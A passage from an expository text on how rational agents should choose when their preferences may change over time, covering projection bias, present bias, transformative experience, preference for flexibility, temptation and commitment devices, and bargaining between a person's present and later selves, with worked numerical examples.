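In 2015 the philosophers Sarah Moss and Brian Hedden each defended the time-slice view of rationality, on which there is no such reason. A time-slice is a person at a single moment, and the view holds that what it is rational for someone to believe or prefer at a given time depends only on their state of mind at that time. Hedden adds that a person should treat their own past and future opinions as they would treat anyone else's, as possible evidence. Part of his case comes from puzzles about personal identity. If a machine copied me twice and destroyed the original,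 it would be hard to say which copy, if either, was me, but each copy could work out what to believe without settling that question.

On this view, we should judge each of Asha's choices separately. If she didn't expect to change her mind, it was reasonable to pay £5 for *Hamilton* in the morning and £5 to swap in the afternoon. Hedden argues that a sequence of choices can be bad even if none of them is irrational, because the person could not choose the whole sequence at any one time. But if Asha knew in the morning that she would swap, paying for *Hamilton* was irrational by her morning preferences alone, because she was spending money on a ticket she knew she wouldn't use.

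Critics object that some faults occur only over a period of time. In a 2016 reply to this kind of view, Podgorski pointed out that we criticise people for how they form, revise and reconsider their attitudes, as well as for the attitudes they hold at any one moment. Jennifer Carr has argued that some basic requirements of rationality link a person's beliefs at different times. If Asha changed her mind about the musicals every minute without learning anything, her preferences would make sense at each moment, but she could never carry out a plan to see either show.

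Hedden has a reply if Asha's beliefs keep changing. He holds that a given body of evidence supports only one opinion, so if Asha switches between two opinions on the same evidence, she must be irrational at least half the time. This reply doesn't work for preferences if it is reasonable to prefer either musical. Defenders of the time-slice view can still say that Asha's instability, like a bad memory, makes it harder for her to get what she wants but doesn't make her irrational.

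## How well future preferences can be predicted

A sophisticated Ines is safe from the monopolist because she knows exactly what she will want tomorrow, but Nadia, at thirty, has to guess what she will want at fifty. Every argument for joining the allotment queue depends on that guess, so she needs to know how far to trust it.

### Projecting present feelings

People usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far they will go. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call this projection bias. In their model, a person's tastes depend on a state, such as how hungry they are or how used they are to owning something. Someone now in state s′ predicts the utility of consuming c in a later state s as

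ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′).

Here u(c, s) is the utility they will actually get, and u(c, s′) is the utility the same thing would give them in their present state. The forecast is correct if α is 0, while an α of 1 means they expect to feel just as they do now.

A moderate bias is enough to change Nadia's decision. When she counted a unit of her later utility as 0.3 of a present one, the plot was worth 13 units to her, more than the 10 she would give up by joining. That calculation used the true later value of 30. If α is ½ and both her utility functions use the same scale, she forecasts a later value of only 17, halfway between 30 and her present 4. The plot then seems worth 9.1, so she declines. She makes this mistake whenever α is above about 0.38.

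Loewenstein and colleagues review evidence of the bias from medicine and the laboratory. In one study, healthy people rated the quality of life on long-term kidney dialysis at 0.39, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. The patients may use the scale differently, but the gap grew when other researchers made such scales more precise. It narrowed when researchers got healthy people to think harder about how they would adapt.

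In another experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to part with it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed that non-owners would pay $3.93, and non-owners guessed that owners would want $4.39. Both guesses lie between the two true prices, and both imply an α of about 0.45. A separate study found that people also underestimate what they themselves will charge for a mug once they own it.

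Hunger is a harder test because everyone has often experienced it. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack to arrive a week later, either fruit or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, and the researchers told them at which of those times the snack would arrive. The table gives the share of each group of fifty who chose an unhealthy snack.

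| | Snack due late in the afternoon | Snack due after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose late in the afternoon | 78% | 44% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

(The study's text implies 42% in the second cell, but its counts give 22 people out of 50.)

People allowed for their future hunger, but not fully. Among those choosing after lunch, the share who picked unhealthy snacks rose from 26% to 56% when the snack was for a hungry afternoon. Among people who were already hungry, the share was 78%, so the rise was a little under three fifths of the gap between 26% and 78%. The study inferred hunger from the time of day rather than measuring it, so these proportions are only a rough guide to α.

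The researchers returned a week later and let everyone choose again. About 70 of the 99 people who had ordered fruit now took an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Projection bias can't easily explain this, because it happened even among people who had been equally hungry on both occasions. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate utility. For example, a chocolate bar might give 100 units of utility at once and 100 later, while fruit gives 25 at once and 200 later. If delayed utility counts half as much as immediate utility (β = ½), fruit is worth 112.5 and the bar 100 when both are a week away, but the bar is worth 150 and fruit 125 when both are available immediately.

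*Psychology and Economics*, DellaVigna's survey of evidence from outside the laboratory, classifies self-control problems as unusual preferences and projection bias as a mistaken belief. Either can make someone abandon a plan. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a stressed student who takes up smoking and plans to quit after graduating, but underestimates how addicted she will be by then. A better forecast might have stopped her from starting, even if she had no present bias.

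### Buying on a cold day

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly looked for projection bias in how weather affects purchases. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied orders for cold-weather items. They estimated that a customer was 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower. The effect is small for such a large drop in temperature, but if customers had correctly predicted how much they would use an item, ordering it on a colder day should not have made them more likely to return it.

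*Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* examines more than forty million vehicle transactions and four million house purchases. The weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people bought a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car, even though most buyers keep a car through many changes of weather.

The weather of the day clearly sways purchases meant to last for years, but it is less certain how much of the effect comes from people misjudging their own future tastes. Buchheim and Kolaska, who look for an effect of the day's weather on advance orders for an outdoor cinema, note that people may expect the current weather to last, or that it may draw their attention to some options. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* finds that shops sell more air conditioners on hot days, and that shoppers then search less and choose less efficient models.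 The paper suggests that memory and attention can explain this.

Whatever their cause, the errors don't cancel out when a purchase is hard to undo. Suppose a coat will give its owner 3 units of value on each of 50 cold days and 1 on each of 50 mild days, for a total of 200. With α = 0.4, a shopper values it at 240 on a cold day and 160 on a mild one. If the same money would buy 220 units of something else, he shouldn't buy the coat. He correctly turns it down on every mild day, but buys it on the first cold one and can't return it. Someone with many chances to sign a lifelong contract faces the same danger, since one day of unusual enthusiasm is enough to make them sign.

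### The end of history illusion

Nadia and Fernando want to predict changes that last for decades, unlike changes in hunger or weather, which soon reverse. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argues that people underestimate these lasting changes too. The researchers recruited 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 through a television show's website. Each person completed a short personality questionnaire, then was randomly assigned to complete it again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared the predictions of 18-year-olds with the memories of 28-year-olds, and so on up the age range, so that both groups were describing the same decade of life. Across the whole range, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

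A second sample of 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, including security, success and pleasure, and the result was the same. Older people remembered and predicted less change in their values than younger people did. The gap between memory and prediction narrowed with age but remained among people over fifty. A third sample, of 7,130 people, answered questions about simpler matters, such as their favourite food and their best friend's name. They too expected fewer changes than older people reported.

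In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, Jarrett (2013) objects that the original researchers didn't follow anyone over time. The older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed, and the younger ones might have been right to expect little change. The researchers had anticipated this objection and used a separate American survey that measured 3,808 people's personalities twice, about nine years apart. They calculated how closely each pair of scores agreed, where 1 would mean no change. Agreement was 0.52 between the survey's measurements, 0.51 between present and remembered personality in their own sample, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People therefore seemed to remember accurately how much they had changed but to predict too little change in the future.

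Jarrett points out that the survey used a different questionnaire. The comparison is also biased. People answer a questionnaire somewhat differently the second time even if they haven't changed, so the survey's 0.52 includes some random error as well as real change. The people making predictions completed both versions in one sitting, which probably made their answers agree more closely.

A more basic objection is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If I am equally likely to become two points more outgoing or two points less, my best prediction is no change, though I am certain to change by two points. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and still found a gap between reported and predicted change. But the study of favourites has a similar problem. If each of my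 five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, "the same" is the best answer to every question, yet I should expect two changes.

In the last study, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert. Some said what they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years, and their answers averaged $129. Others said what they would pay to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play in the coming week, and their answers averaged $80. The researchers conclude that people overpay to indulge their present tastes. Jarrett replies that the second group may have heard disappointing albums from the band since, or already seen it many times. A careful buyer would allow for both possibilities, but a buyer who doesn't is partly misjudging the band, not only themselves.

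It is well established that people expect to change less than older people remember changing. It is unclear how much of this gap is error, because most of the studies compared different people at a single point in time.

Studies that follow people over time can also separate the effect of a job from the effect of who chooses it. Pettigrew mentions work by Anat Bardi and colleagues when discussing Aneri, who expects police work to make her value conformity more. In 2014, Bardi's group published three longitudinal studies, one each of new police recruits, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three, people's values already fitted their new situation early on. Values adapted most clearly among the migrants, whose lives had changed the most.

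Police officers may value conformity mainly because people who already value it join the police, so Aneri can't assume the job would change her values. On the figures used earlier, police work is worth 3 to her if her values stay the same and 7 if they change, while conservation work is worth 6 either way. If the chance of a change is 50%, police work has an expected later value of 5 and is the worse choice however much weight she gives her later self. Even if she counted only her later self, the chance would have to exceed 75% for police work to be the better choice.

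### Do people foresee their own present bias?

A person can predict their tastes accurately and still not foresee what they will do when a benefit is immediate. In his 2015 experiment, Halevy had students choose between payments a week apart and let them choose again four weeks later. About half were time consistent. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, meaning that on a given date, delaying both payments equally didn't change which one they preferred, so present bias can't explain their reversals.

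Choices about when to receive money are hard to interpret, because a student who receives £10 today doesn't have to spend it today. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger avoided this problem in 2015 by having students at Berkeley divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. When the first date arrived and the students could revise their plans, they assigned about 9% fewer tasks to that date. The same researchers found very little present bias in choices about money. In 2021 Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer combined 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles and found that people are present-biased on average. They also found signs of modest selective reporting, and correcting for it weakened the difference between money and other rewards.

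Read and van Leeuwen thought their participants knew they would want chocolate, but demanded more self-control of their later selves than of their present ones. However, they didn't ask participants to predict their later choices. In 2019, Augenblick and Matthew Rabin asked 100 participants to choose how many unpleasant tasks to do at various wages, and to predict what they would choose on later dates. Participants wanted to do 10 to 12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which corresponds to a β of about 0.83. They predicted little of this reduction, so they were close to naive.

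Still, some people know themselves well enough to want a commitment. In an experiment published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until a date or balance they chose. It paid no extra interest, yet 28% of those offered it accepted. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open an account.

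Most customers still said no, and ordinary markets sell few commitments of this kind. Laibson argued in 2015 that present-biased people often have good reason to refuse them, and that others refuse because they don't see their own bias. Ravi, for example, values a later day's exercise at 2 units in advance. Suppose a contract would force him to exercise on a set day even if he were ill, when exercise would cost him 30 units instead of 6. Exercising while ill is worth ½ × (10 − 30) = −10 units to him in advance. If the chance of illness is p, the contract is worth 2(1 − p) − 10p, so he should refuse it if p is above one in six. If p is 10%, the contract is worth only 0.8 units, and even a small fee would put him off.

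If Ravi is naive, the contract seems to offer him nothing except the risk of having to exercise while ill. So low demand for commitment is poor evidence that people lack present bias.

### Experiences that nobody can imagine in advance

L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, people can't forecast what they will value, however careful they are. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. Tasting a durian for the first time is a trivial example, and becoming a parent is an important one. If the value of parenthood to a person depends partly on what it is like, they can't know that value before they choose, so they can't assign the utility that expected utility theory requires.

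Paul suggests deciding such cases by asking whether we want to discover what the experience is like. Pettigrew replies that this ignores everything else that matters to the choice, which is no more justified than considering only its moral value.

He and several other philosophers prefer what he calls the fine-graining response, which treats my own utility as one more uncertain fact. Suppose 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12, and I have no reason to think I differ from them. If I apply to adopt and am sure to succeed, the expected utility is

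0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

If remaining childless is worth 0, I shouldn't apply. I can decide this without knowing what parenthood is like, because I only need to know how much I am likely to value it. The method also works when an experience changes a person's values. In *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew assigns probabilities to a person's possible future utilities together with the possible states of the world.

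Paul objects that people who decide by relying on statistics about strangers are alienated from the choice, because they have replaced their own perspective with those statistics. She contrasts this with choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream, where someone who has eaten both can imagine eating each. Pettigrew answers that someone deciding whether to have a child consults parents because their experience is evidence about that person's own utilities, which is different from adopting the majority's moral opinion because one lacks the courage to form one's own.

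The experiments on projection bias strengthen his reply. The Amsterdam employees had been hungry on thousands of afternoons but still misjudged what they would want on another. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis also described it less accurately than patients did. If imagination is this unreliable for familiar states, there seems little reason to base a choice on it alone when other people can report what happened to them.

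But parents report how they value parenthood after it has changed them. Their testimony helps prospective parents predict what they will think later. It doesn't help them decide how much that later opinion should count now. Harman's fourteen-year-old could collect any number of sincere reports from mothers who were glad they hadn't waited, but they wouldn't settle whether she should wait.

Sarah Moss has a different objection to the fine-graining response. She holds that degrees of confidence can count as knowledge, and that only those that do can give us reasons to act. Suppose you meet a 35-year-old man and are 0.7% confident that he will die within a year, because 0.7% of all living people do. On her view, you don't know that this is his chance, since you can't rule out that the rate is quite different for men or for 35-year-olds. A prospective parent who relies on figures for all parents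 is in the same position. Moss thinks such statistics are good enough when little is at stake, as in choosing between Marmite and Vegemite.

Moss thinks we should still use decision theory, but apply it only to the probabilities we know, which may be a range. Suppose I know only that between 20% and 30% of people like me value parenthood at −12, that 10% value it at 10, and that the rest value it at 3. The expected utility of adopting then lies between −0.8 and 0.7. Under a permissive rule, I may choose any option that is best for some probability in the range, so I may adopt or not. Under a strict rule, an option has to be best for every probability in the range, and neither adopting nor not adopting is.

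Pettigrew points out that this problem also arises outside transformative experiences. A doctor may know that a treatment cures 98% of patients and makes the others much worse, but not know whether her own patient belongs to a group with different odds. He also thinks that copying a single statistic leaves us with unjustified confidence, whether or not we call it knowledge, and that we can correct this.

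Suppose I am moderately anxious and suspect that this affects how much people value parenthood. I think there is a 50% chance that anxious parents are like other parents, and a 50% chance that half of them value parenthood at −12, 40% at 3 and 10% at 10. The expected utility is −0.8 in the first case and −3.8 in the second. Since I don't know which is true, I should use the average, −2.3.

Moss could reply that I still don't know my chances, because I may have overlooked some other trait that matters. That is true, but ignoring the evidence I have wouldn't improve my estimate. A more suitable comparison group sometimes gives a better one. Nadia would learn little by asking current allotment holders, since people who never came to love gardening have given up their plots or never joined the waiting list. She should find people who were as bored by gardening at thirty as she is, and ask how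 many had changed their minds by fifty.

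## Keeping options open or closing them

Suppose Nadia asks around and finds that half of the people who were bored by gardening at thirty came to love it by fifty. She now has reliable odds but still doesn't know whether she will want a garden. She can hedge by paying to keep both possibilities open until she finds out.

Economists analyse this as a choice between menus, where a menu is a set of options from which the agent will later pick one. Joining the allotment queue gives Nadia a menu of two options, taking a plot or going without, while staying out leaves her only the option of going without.

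### Menus for an uncertain taste

An agent that knows exactly what it will want can judge a menu by the item it will pick. Extra items make no difference, so a menu of two things is never better than both of the menus that offer just one of them. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people for whom the longer menu can be better than both. He proved that if extra options never make a menu worse, and a few mild conditions hold, a person chooses as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a menu x is then

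V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s),

where the maximum is over the items b on the menu and the sum is over the possible later tastes s. U(b, s) is the value of item b under taste s, multiplied by the probability of that taste.

For example, someone decides in the morning where to have lunch. By her morning taste, a vegetarian dish is worth 6 and a hamburger 2, but there is a 50% chance that these values will have reversed by noon. A restaurant that serves both is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 6 = 6, because she will order whichever she then prefers. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4. She should give up as much as 2 units of value for the longer menu.

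Kreps's theorem guarantees that some list of possible tastes explains the person's choices, but several lists may explain them equally well. Suppose a diner always prefers a menu with more dishes, chosen from soup, curry and pie. On one list, she may want any one of the three dishes, and the other two will be worth nothing to her. On another, she may have any one of three rankings, with values of 2, 1 and 0 for the dishes in order: soup, pie, curry; curry, soup, pie; or pie, curry, soup. If the tastes on each list are equally likely, both lists imply that she prefers longer menus.

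Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this problem by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose the diner can have soup or a coin toss between curry and pie, and we offer to add a coin toss between soup and curry. If she will want only one dish, the addition is useless, because each toss that includes the dish gives her the same chance of getting it. But if she turns out to like curry best and soup next, the new toss is worth 1.5 to her and the old one only 1. Whether she values the addition tells us which list is right. Dekel and colleagues prove that with menus of lotteries the set of possible later tastes is essentially unique, as long as each of those tastes follows expected utility theory. They also dropped Kreps's assumption that extra options never do harm. (In a later corrigendum, Dekel and colleagues had to strengthen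 the axioms behind two of their three formulas.)

Even then, the choice of menu doesn't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it would be, because a 50% chance of gaining 4 units from the hamburger adds as much to the menu's value as a 25% chance of gaining 8. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, tries to separate them by letting the choice among menus depend on the information a person has. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, use what the person later orders. If she orders the hamburger on half of all days, the probability that she prefers it is ½, and the rest of its effect on the menu's value must come from how much she enjoys it.

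### When a shorter menu is better

Other people choose a vegetarian restaurant because it doesn't serve hamburgers. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, from whom the lunch example comes, give such a person a different formula:

U(A) = max(u + v) − max v.

Both maxima are over the items on menu A. The function u ranks meals when the diner can commit to one in advance, and v measures how tempting each meal is. At lunch she orders the item with the highest u + v. Exercising self-control lowers her utility by the difference between the v of the most tempting item and the v of what she orders.

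Let u be 6 for the vegetarian dish and 2 for the hamburger, as before, and let v be 0 for the vegetarian dish and 3 for the hamburger. With both on the menu, she orders the vegetarian dish, since 6 + 0 is more than 2 + 3. But having to resist the hamburger reduces the menu's value by 3, to 6 − 3 = 3. If v is 5 for the hamburger instead, she orders the hamburger, since 2 + 5 is more than 6 + 0, and the menu is worth 7 − 5 = 2.

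| | Vegetarian dish only | Hamburger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain taste | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Hamburger tempts her by 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Hamburger tempts her by 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The uncertain diner and the strongly tempted diner may both order a hamburger at noon. Only their choice of restaurant that morning tells them apart, because the uncertain diner would pay to have hamburgers on the menu, while the tempted diner would pay to keep them off.

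The main axiom behind the temptation formula is that combining two menus never produces one that is better than the better menu or worse than the worse one. The preferences of the uncertain diner in the first row violate it. Gul and Pesendorfer recognise that some kinds of temptation violate it too. Someone may find it easy to resist one cake but hard to resist a whole trolley of them, which makes the combined menu worse than either of its parts.

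Gul and Pesendorfer's diner is dynamically consistent. She has the same preferences all day, but they are over pairs of a menu and a meal, and she prefers eating the vegetarian dish from a menu without a hamburger to eating it from a menu with one. On this account, committing her to a menu without the hamburger makes her unambiguously better off. If her noon self has different preferences, as Strotz assumed, the same commitment may help one self and harm the other. Yet Gul and Pesendorfer point out that when she has no self-control, the two accounts predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether the craving at noon is a preference that deserves some weight or only a burden to her.

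### A cabin or a beach flat

A person may expect her tastes to change without knowing whether the change should be treated as a discovery or as a craving. Suppose Marta wants a holiday home that she will keep for life. She now values a forest cabin at 10 and a beach flat at 2, but there is a 50% chance that these values will swap within a year. She can buy the cabin now, or wait a year and buy whichever she then prefers.

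Let e be the probability that Marta would, on reflection, accept the new taste as authoritative if it came. Her present self judges this by considering how the change would come about. She might accept the taste if she discovered something she had missed over a few summers by the sea, and reject it if she had only picked up her new friends' snobbery. Her later self will want the flat in either case.

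| | Tastes stay the same | Tastes reverse, and she would accept the change | Tastes reverse, and she would reject the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | ½ | ½e | ½(1 − e) |
| Buy the cabin now | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Buying now has an expected value of 5 + e + 5(1 − e) = 10 − 4e. Waiting has an expected value of 5 + 5e + (1 − e) = 6 + 4e, so she should wait if e is more than ½. When e is 1, her later taste counts in full, as in Kreps's formula. When e is 0, she is like a diner who knows she may give in to temptation, and she should buy the cabin before she can change her mind.

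A higher chance of reversal makes the choice between waiting and buying matter more, but it doesn't change which is better. If the chance is p, waiting beats buying by 8p(2e − 1), which is positive whenever e is more than ½, for any p above 0.

The chance of reversal does matter if waiting costs something. Suppose Marta has to pay a fee worth f units to keep both properties available for a year. She should then wait only if

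e > ½ + f/(16p).

With p = ½, a fee of 1 raises the threshold to 5/8, and a fee of 4 raises it to 1, so waiting is never better. With p = 1/8, a fee of 1 is enough to raise the threshold to 1. If waiting saves her money, perhaps because she can earn interest on the price, f is negative and the threshold falls below ½.

Public planners face Marta's problem too. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, observed that Americans in 1973 no longer judged energy policy by the standards of 1953, because they had come to care more about the environment. Planners usually plan as if today's preferences were permanent, but he thought they may well reject the plan that looks best today for one that is easier to adjust. One way to justify this is what he called the hindsight criterion, which is to choose the policy people will probably judge best in the end. This is equivalent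 to setting e at 1. Witsenhausen thought it made sense only if people's preferences grow wiser with experience, and he expected historians to see at best a slight trend in that direction.

Marta would do even better with a contract that let her switch to the flat only after a change she would now accept. She would then get 10 in every case. When e is ½, buying and waiting are each worth 8, so the contract would be worth 2 units to her. But someone would have to enforce it against her later self, who would always claim to have made a discovery.

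### A minimum level of saving

An agent can sometimes get part of the benefit of such a contract without anyone checking its reasons. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a saver whose later self knows something useful but is also biased in a known direction. The saver chooses in advance which combinations of spending and saving the later self can pick from.

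Suppose Omar has £100 to divide between this year and his retirement. If he spends c this year and keeps k, his utility by the standards he has beforehand is θ ln c + ln k. The number θ measures how much he will need money this year. He doesn't know θ yet, but it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. When he decides how much to spend, he will know θ, but present bias will make him maximise θ ln c + 0.8 ln k instead. Nobody else can observe θ.

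If Omar leaves himself free to choose, he will save too little at every level of need. If he fixes the amount in advance, he can't respond to his needs. The best compromise is to require himself to save at least £44.44 and let his later self decide whether to save more.

| Need (θ) | Saving he wants in advance | Saving if he is free to choose | Saving with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £66.67 | £61.54 | £61.54 |
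| 1 | £50.00 | £44.44 | £44.44 |
| 1.25 | £44.44 | £39.02 | £44.44 |
| 1.5 | £40.00 | £34.78 | £44.44 |

The minimum affects him only when his need is above 1. His need averages 1.25 in those cases, and £44.44 is the amount he would want in advance to save if his need were 1.25. When his need is close to 1.5, he has to save more than even his earlier self would like, because there is no way to check his need and adjust the minimum to it.

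By his earlier standards, Omar loses nothing by ruling out the choices he would later make in great need. At any need above 1.2, his biased later self wants to spend as much as his earlier self would want to spend at a need above 1.5, which never occurs, so no possible need could justify those choices. Amador and colleagues show that the best minimum goes a little further and also restricts some choices that a real need could have justified.

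The stronger the bias, the higher the minimum should be. If Omar gave retirement a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the minimum would rise to £48.28. At a weight of 0.5 or less, he should leave himself no choice and save £50 whatever his need. He can impose the rule by putting the minimum in an account that he can't withdraw from before retirement. A similar result holds for savers who can resist temptation but find doing so unpleasant, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

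A simple minimum isn't always best. If f is the probability density of θ, F is the probability that the need is no greater than θ, and β is the weight on retirement, the condition is that

(1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards the level at which the minimum takes effect. This holds if all levels of need are equally likely, as in Omar's case, or if higher levels are more likely. It also holds for most other distributions when the bias is weak. It fails if the density drops steeply over some range. Omar could then gain by removing a band of middle options, because he would be more likely to move to the higher level of saving next to the gap than to the lower one.

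The best arrangement may waste money, for example through a penalty that nobody receives. Amador and colleagues had claimed that such waste is unnecessary when only two levels of need are possible, and also at the highest levels when need varies continuously. Ambrus and Egorov (2013) showed in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* that both claims are wrong. The argument for a minimum also assumes that need has an upper limit. Without that limit, complete freedom is sometimes best.

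A minimum works for Omar because his bias always pushes him towards spending, so his most extreme choices are the least trustworthy. It can't help Marta, because she would buy the same flat whether her taste was one she would accept or one she would reject.

### Trading when tastes may change

An agent that puts no value on flexibility will sell it too cheaply. Suppose Marta would accept any change in her taste, and has a voucher that she can exchange next year for either a cabin or a flat. If she ignores the possibility of a change, she will see the voucher as a claim to the cabin and will give up the right to the flat for a penny. If her taste then reverses, which has a 50% chance of happening, the buyer can charge her almost 8 units to get that right back.

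She can protect herself by charging at least 4 units for the right to the flat, because a voucher for either property is worth 10 to her and a voucher for the cabin alone is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. The buyer can't expect a profit at that price. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, conclude more generally that agents with changing tastes are immune to manipulation only if they assign a premium to flexibility.

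In the 2002 version of the paper, Kraus and Sagi derive this premium without assuming that agents know how likely each taste is. Their agent can rank some future options but not others. It requires only that it never later choose something it could already have ruled out. So it will give up an option only if what remains is at least as good under every taste it considers possible. Marta could give up a cabin with a leaking roof if she kept an otherwise identical one with a sound roof, but she would want payment to give up the flat.

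This requirement is stronger than it looks. Kraus and Sagi imagine someone who will be in the mood for either a Shakespeare play or a comic opera, but never for anything in between. Suppose she can choose either show, and is then also offered a lottery that gives her one or the other at random, with a tiny chance of $10,000 instead. The lottery shouldn't matter to her, because in either mood she would choose the show she wanted. Their original condition implies that the lottery does matter, because it requires her to allow for moods in which she is nearly indifferent between the shows. They offer a weaker version that allows for tastes as extreme as hers.

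Their theory also excludes any wish for commitment. It fits Marta if she would accept whatever taste she develops, but it doesn't fit Omar, or Marta if her e is below ½. If she expects to reject the change, she should be glad to lose the right to the flat and should make sure she can't buy it back.

Kraus and Sagi also find that agents with changing tastes keep trading contingent claims after they would otherwise have stopped. A contingent claim is a contract that pays only if a particular event happens. If people can buy claims on every relevant event and their tastes stay fixed, they can make all the trades they need at the start. For example, if Marta wants extra money in a sunny summer, she can buy a claim that pays in sunny summers, and she has no reason to trade again when the sun comes out. But if she comes to love the beach, she may want more of these claims than she first bought,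 even though the weather forecast hasn't changed.

Kraus and Sagi expect more trading and more volatile prices when people's tastes change. They construct a market equilibrium in which such people trade but nobody can make a riskless profit from them. Frequent trading after a change of taste therefore does not by itself show that someone is exploiting the traders.

### Why nobody sells insurance against a change of taste

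Marta might like to buy the cabin now and insure herself against coming to prefer the beach. Suppose a policy pays £20,000 if she does. Since there is a 50% chance of this, a premium of £10,000 would cover the expected payout. But the insurer can't observe what she prefers, so she and every other customer can claim the money whatever their taste. The insurer would have to charge £20,000, and nobody would buy the policy. A fire insurer avoids this problem because it can inspect the damage.

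The insurer could lose money even on honest customers, because people can influence their own tastes. Once Marta has the policy, a change of taste costs her less, so she may spend more weekends at the beach. If the probability that her tastes change rises to 80% as a result, the expected payment rises to £16,000, and the insurer loses an average of £6,000 on a policy priced at £10,000.

Amador and colleagues leave insurance out of their model, so their rule restricts Omar's choices without moving money from cases of low need to cases of high need. They do this partly to study commitment on its own, and partly because people may have access to a locked account but not to an insurance contract. They note that if an outsider could verify Omar's need, a contract could specify the right level of saving for each case and remove the temptation. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with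 Costly Verification*, find that when checking costs little, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The agent can choose anything up to the limit, or ask for an audit and do what its true situation justifies. Omar could use such a clause if he had a hospital bill to show, but Marta has no comparable evidence that she has come to love the sea.

The insurer could pay out after events that often change people's tastes, such as the birth of a child. It could check these events easily, but many people would have a child and keep their old tastes, while other people's tastes would change for no visible reason. So Marta would still bear much of the risk she wanted to insure.

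A seller could instead offer Marta the right to exchange her cabin for a beach flat. If she can't resell the flat, she has no reason to use this right unless she prefers the beach, so nobody has to check whether she does. If she can resell it, she will also make the exchange whenever flats have become more expensive than cabins, and the seller will have to charge her for that.

But the right to exchange gives her the same choice next year as waiting would. She could use it after a change she would now reject as easily as after one she would now accept. If e is below ½, she shouldn't take the right even if it is free.

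## Bargains and bequests between present and later selves

An insurer can't cover Marta against a change of taste, because only she knows what she prefers. Her later self will know, which suggests that Marta could make a deal with that self instead. A person's present and later selves may want different things, but an agreement between them can sometimes leave both better off.

### A contract between two selves

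Suppose that Fernando has 100 units of money at forty and cares only about charity, but at seventy he will care only about his children. Any money he keeps will double by then, and neither self minds when the money arrives. If he keeps it all, his later self will give 200 units to the children. He therefore gives all 100 units to charity now, and the children get nothing.

Suppose the two selves could sign a binding contract to wait and divide the 200 units. Any division that gives charity more than 100 and leaves something for the children is better for both. Charity could get 110 or 190, for example, so the selves need a way to choose.

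The mathematician John Nash proposed one in 1950. The parties pick the division that maximises the product of their gains, each measured from what they would get without an agreement. If charity gets x, the present self gains x − 100 and the later self gains 200 − x. The product

(x − 100)(200 − x)

is largest at x = 150, so charity gets 150 units and the children get 50.

This assumes that each extra unit of money is worth the same to the self who wants it. If the later self's utility were the square root of what his children receive, the first few units would matter most to him, so he would settle for less. The product would then be largest when charity gets about 167 units and the children get 33.

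Nash's method doesn't require a common scale for the two selves, which Aneri needed to average her utilities. Doubling one self's utility function doubles every product and leaves the best division unchanged. But the result depends on what would happen without a contract. If Fernando couldn't touch the money until he was seventy, his children would get all 200 units anyway, and his later self would have no reason to sign.

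Fernando at forty also has to set the terms for both his present and later selves. If he could lock up all 200 units for charity at no cost, and cared about nothing else, he would do that and offer his children nothing. He has a selfish reason to share only if the plan needs his later self's cooperation, perhaps because the money will double only if he keeps running a small business. Even then, he would offer 50 units only if that was the least that would secure this cooperation or if he wanted to be fair.

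### Making the contract hold

At seventy, Fernando can give his children 50 units by keeping the contract or 200 by breaking it. The money has already doubled, so unless he is resolute, he will break it.

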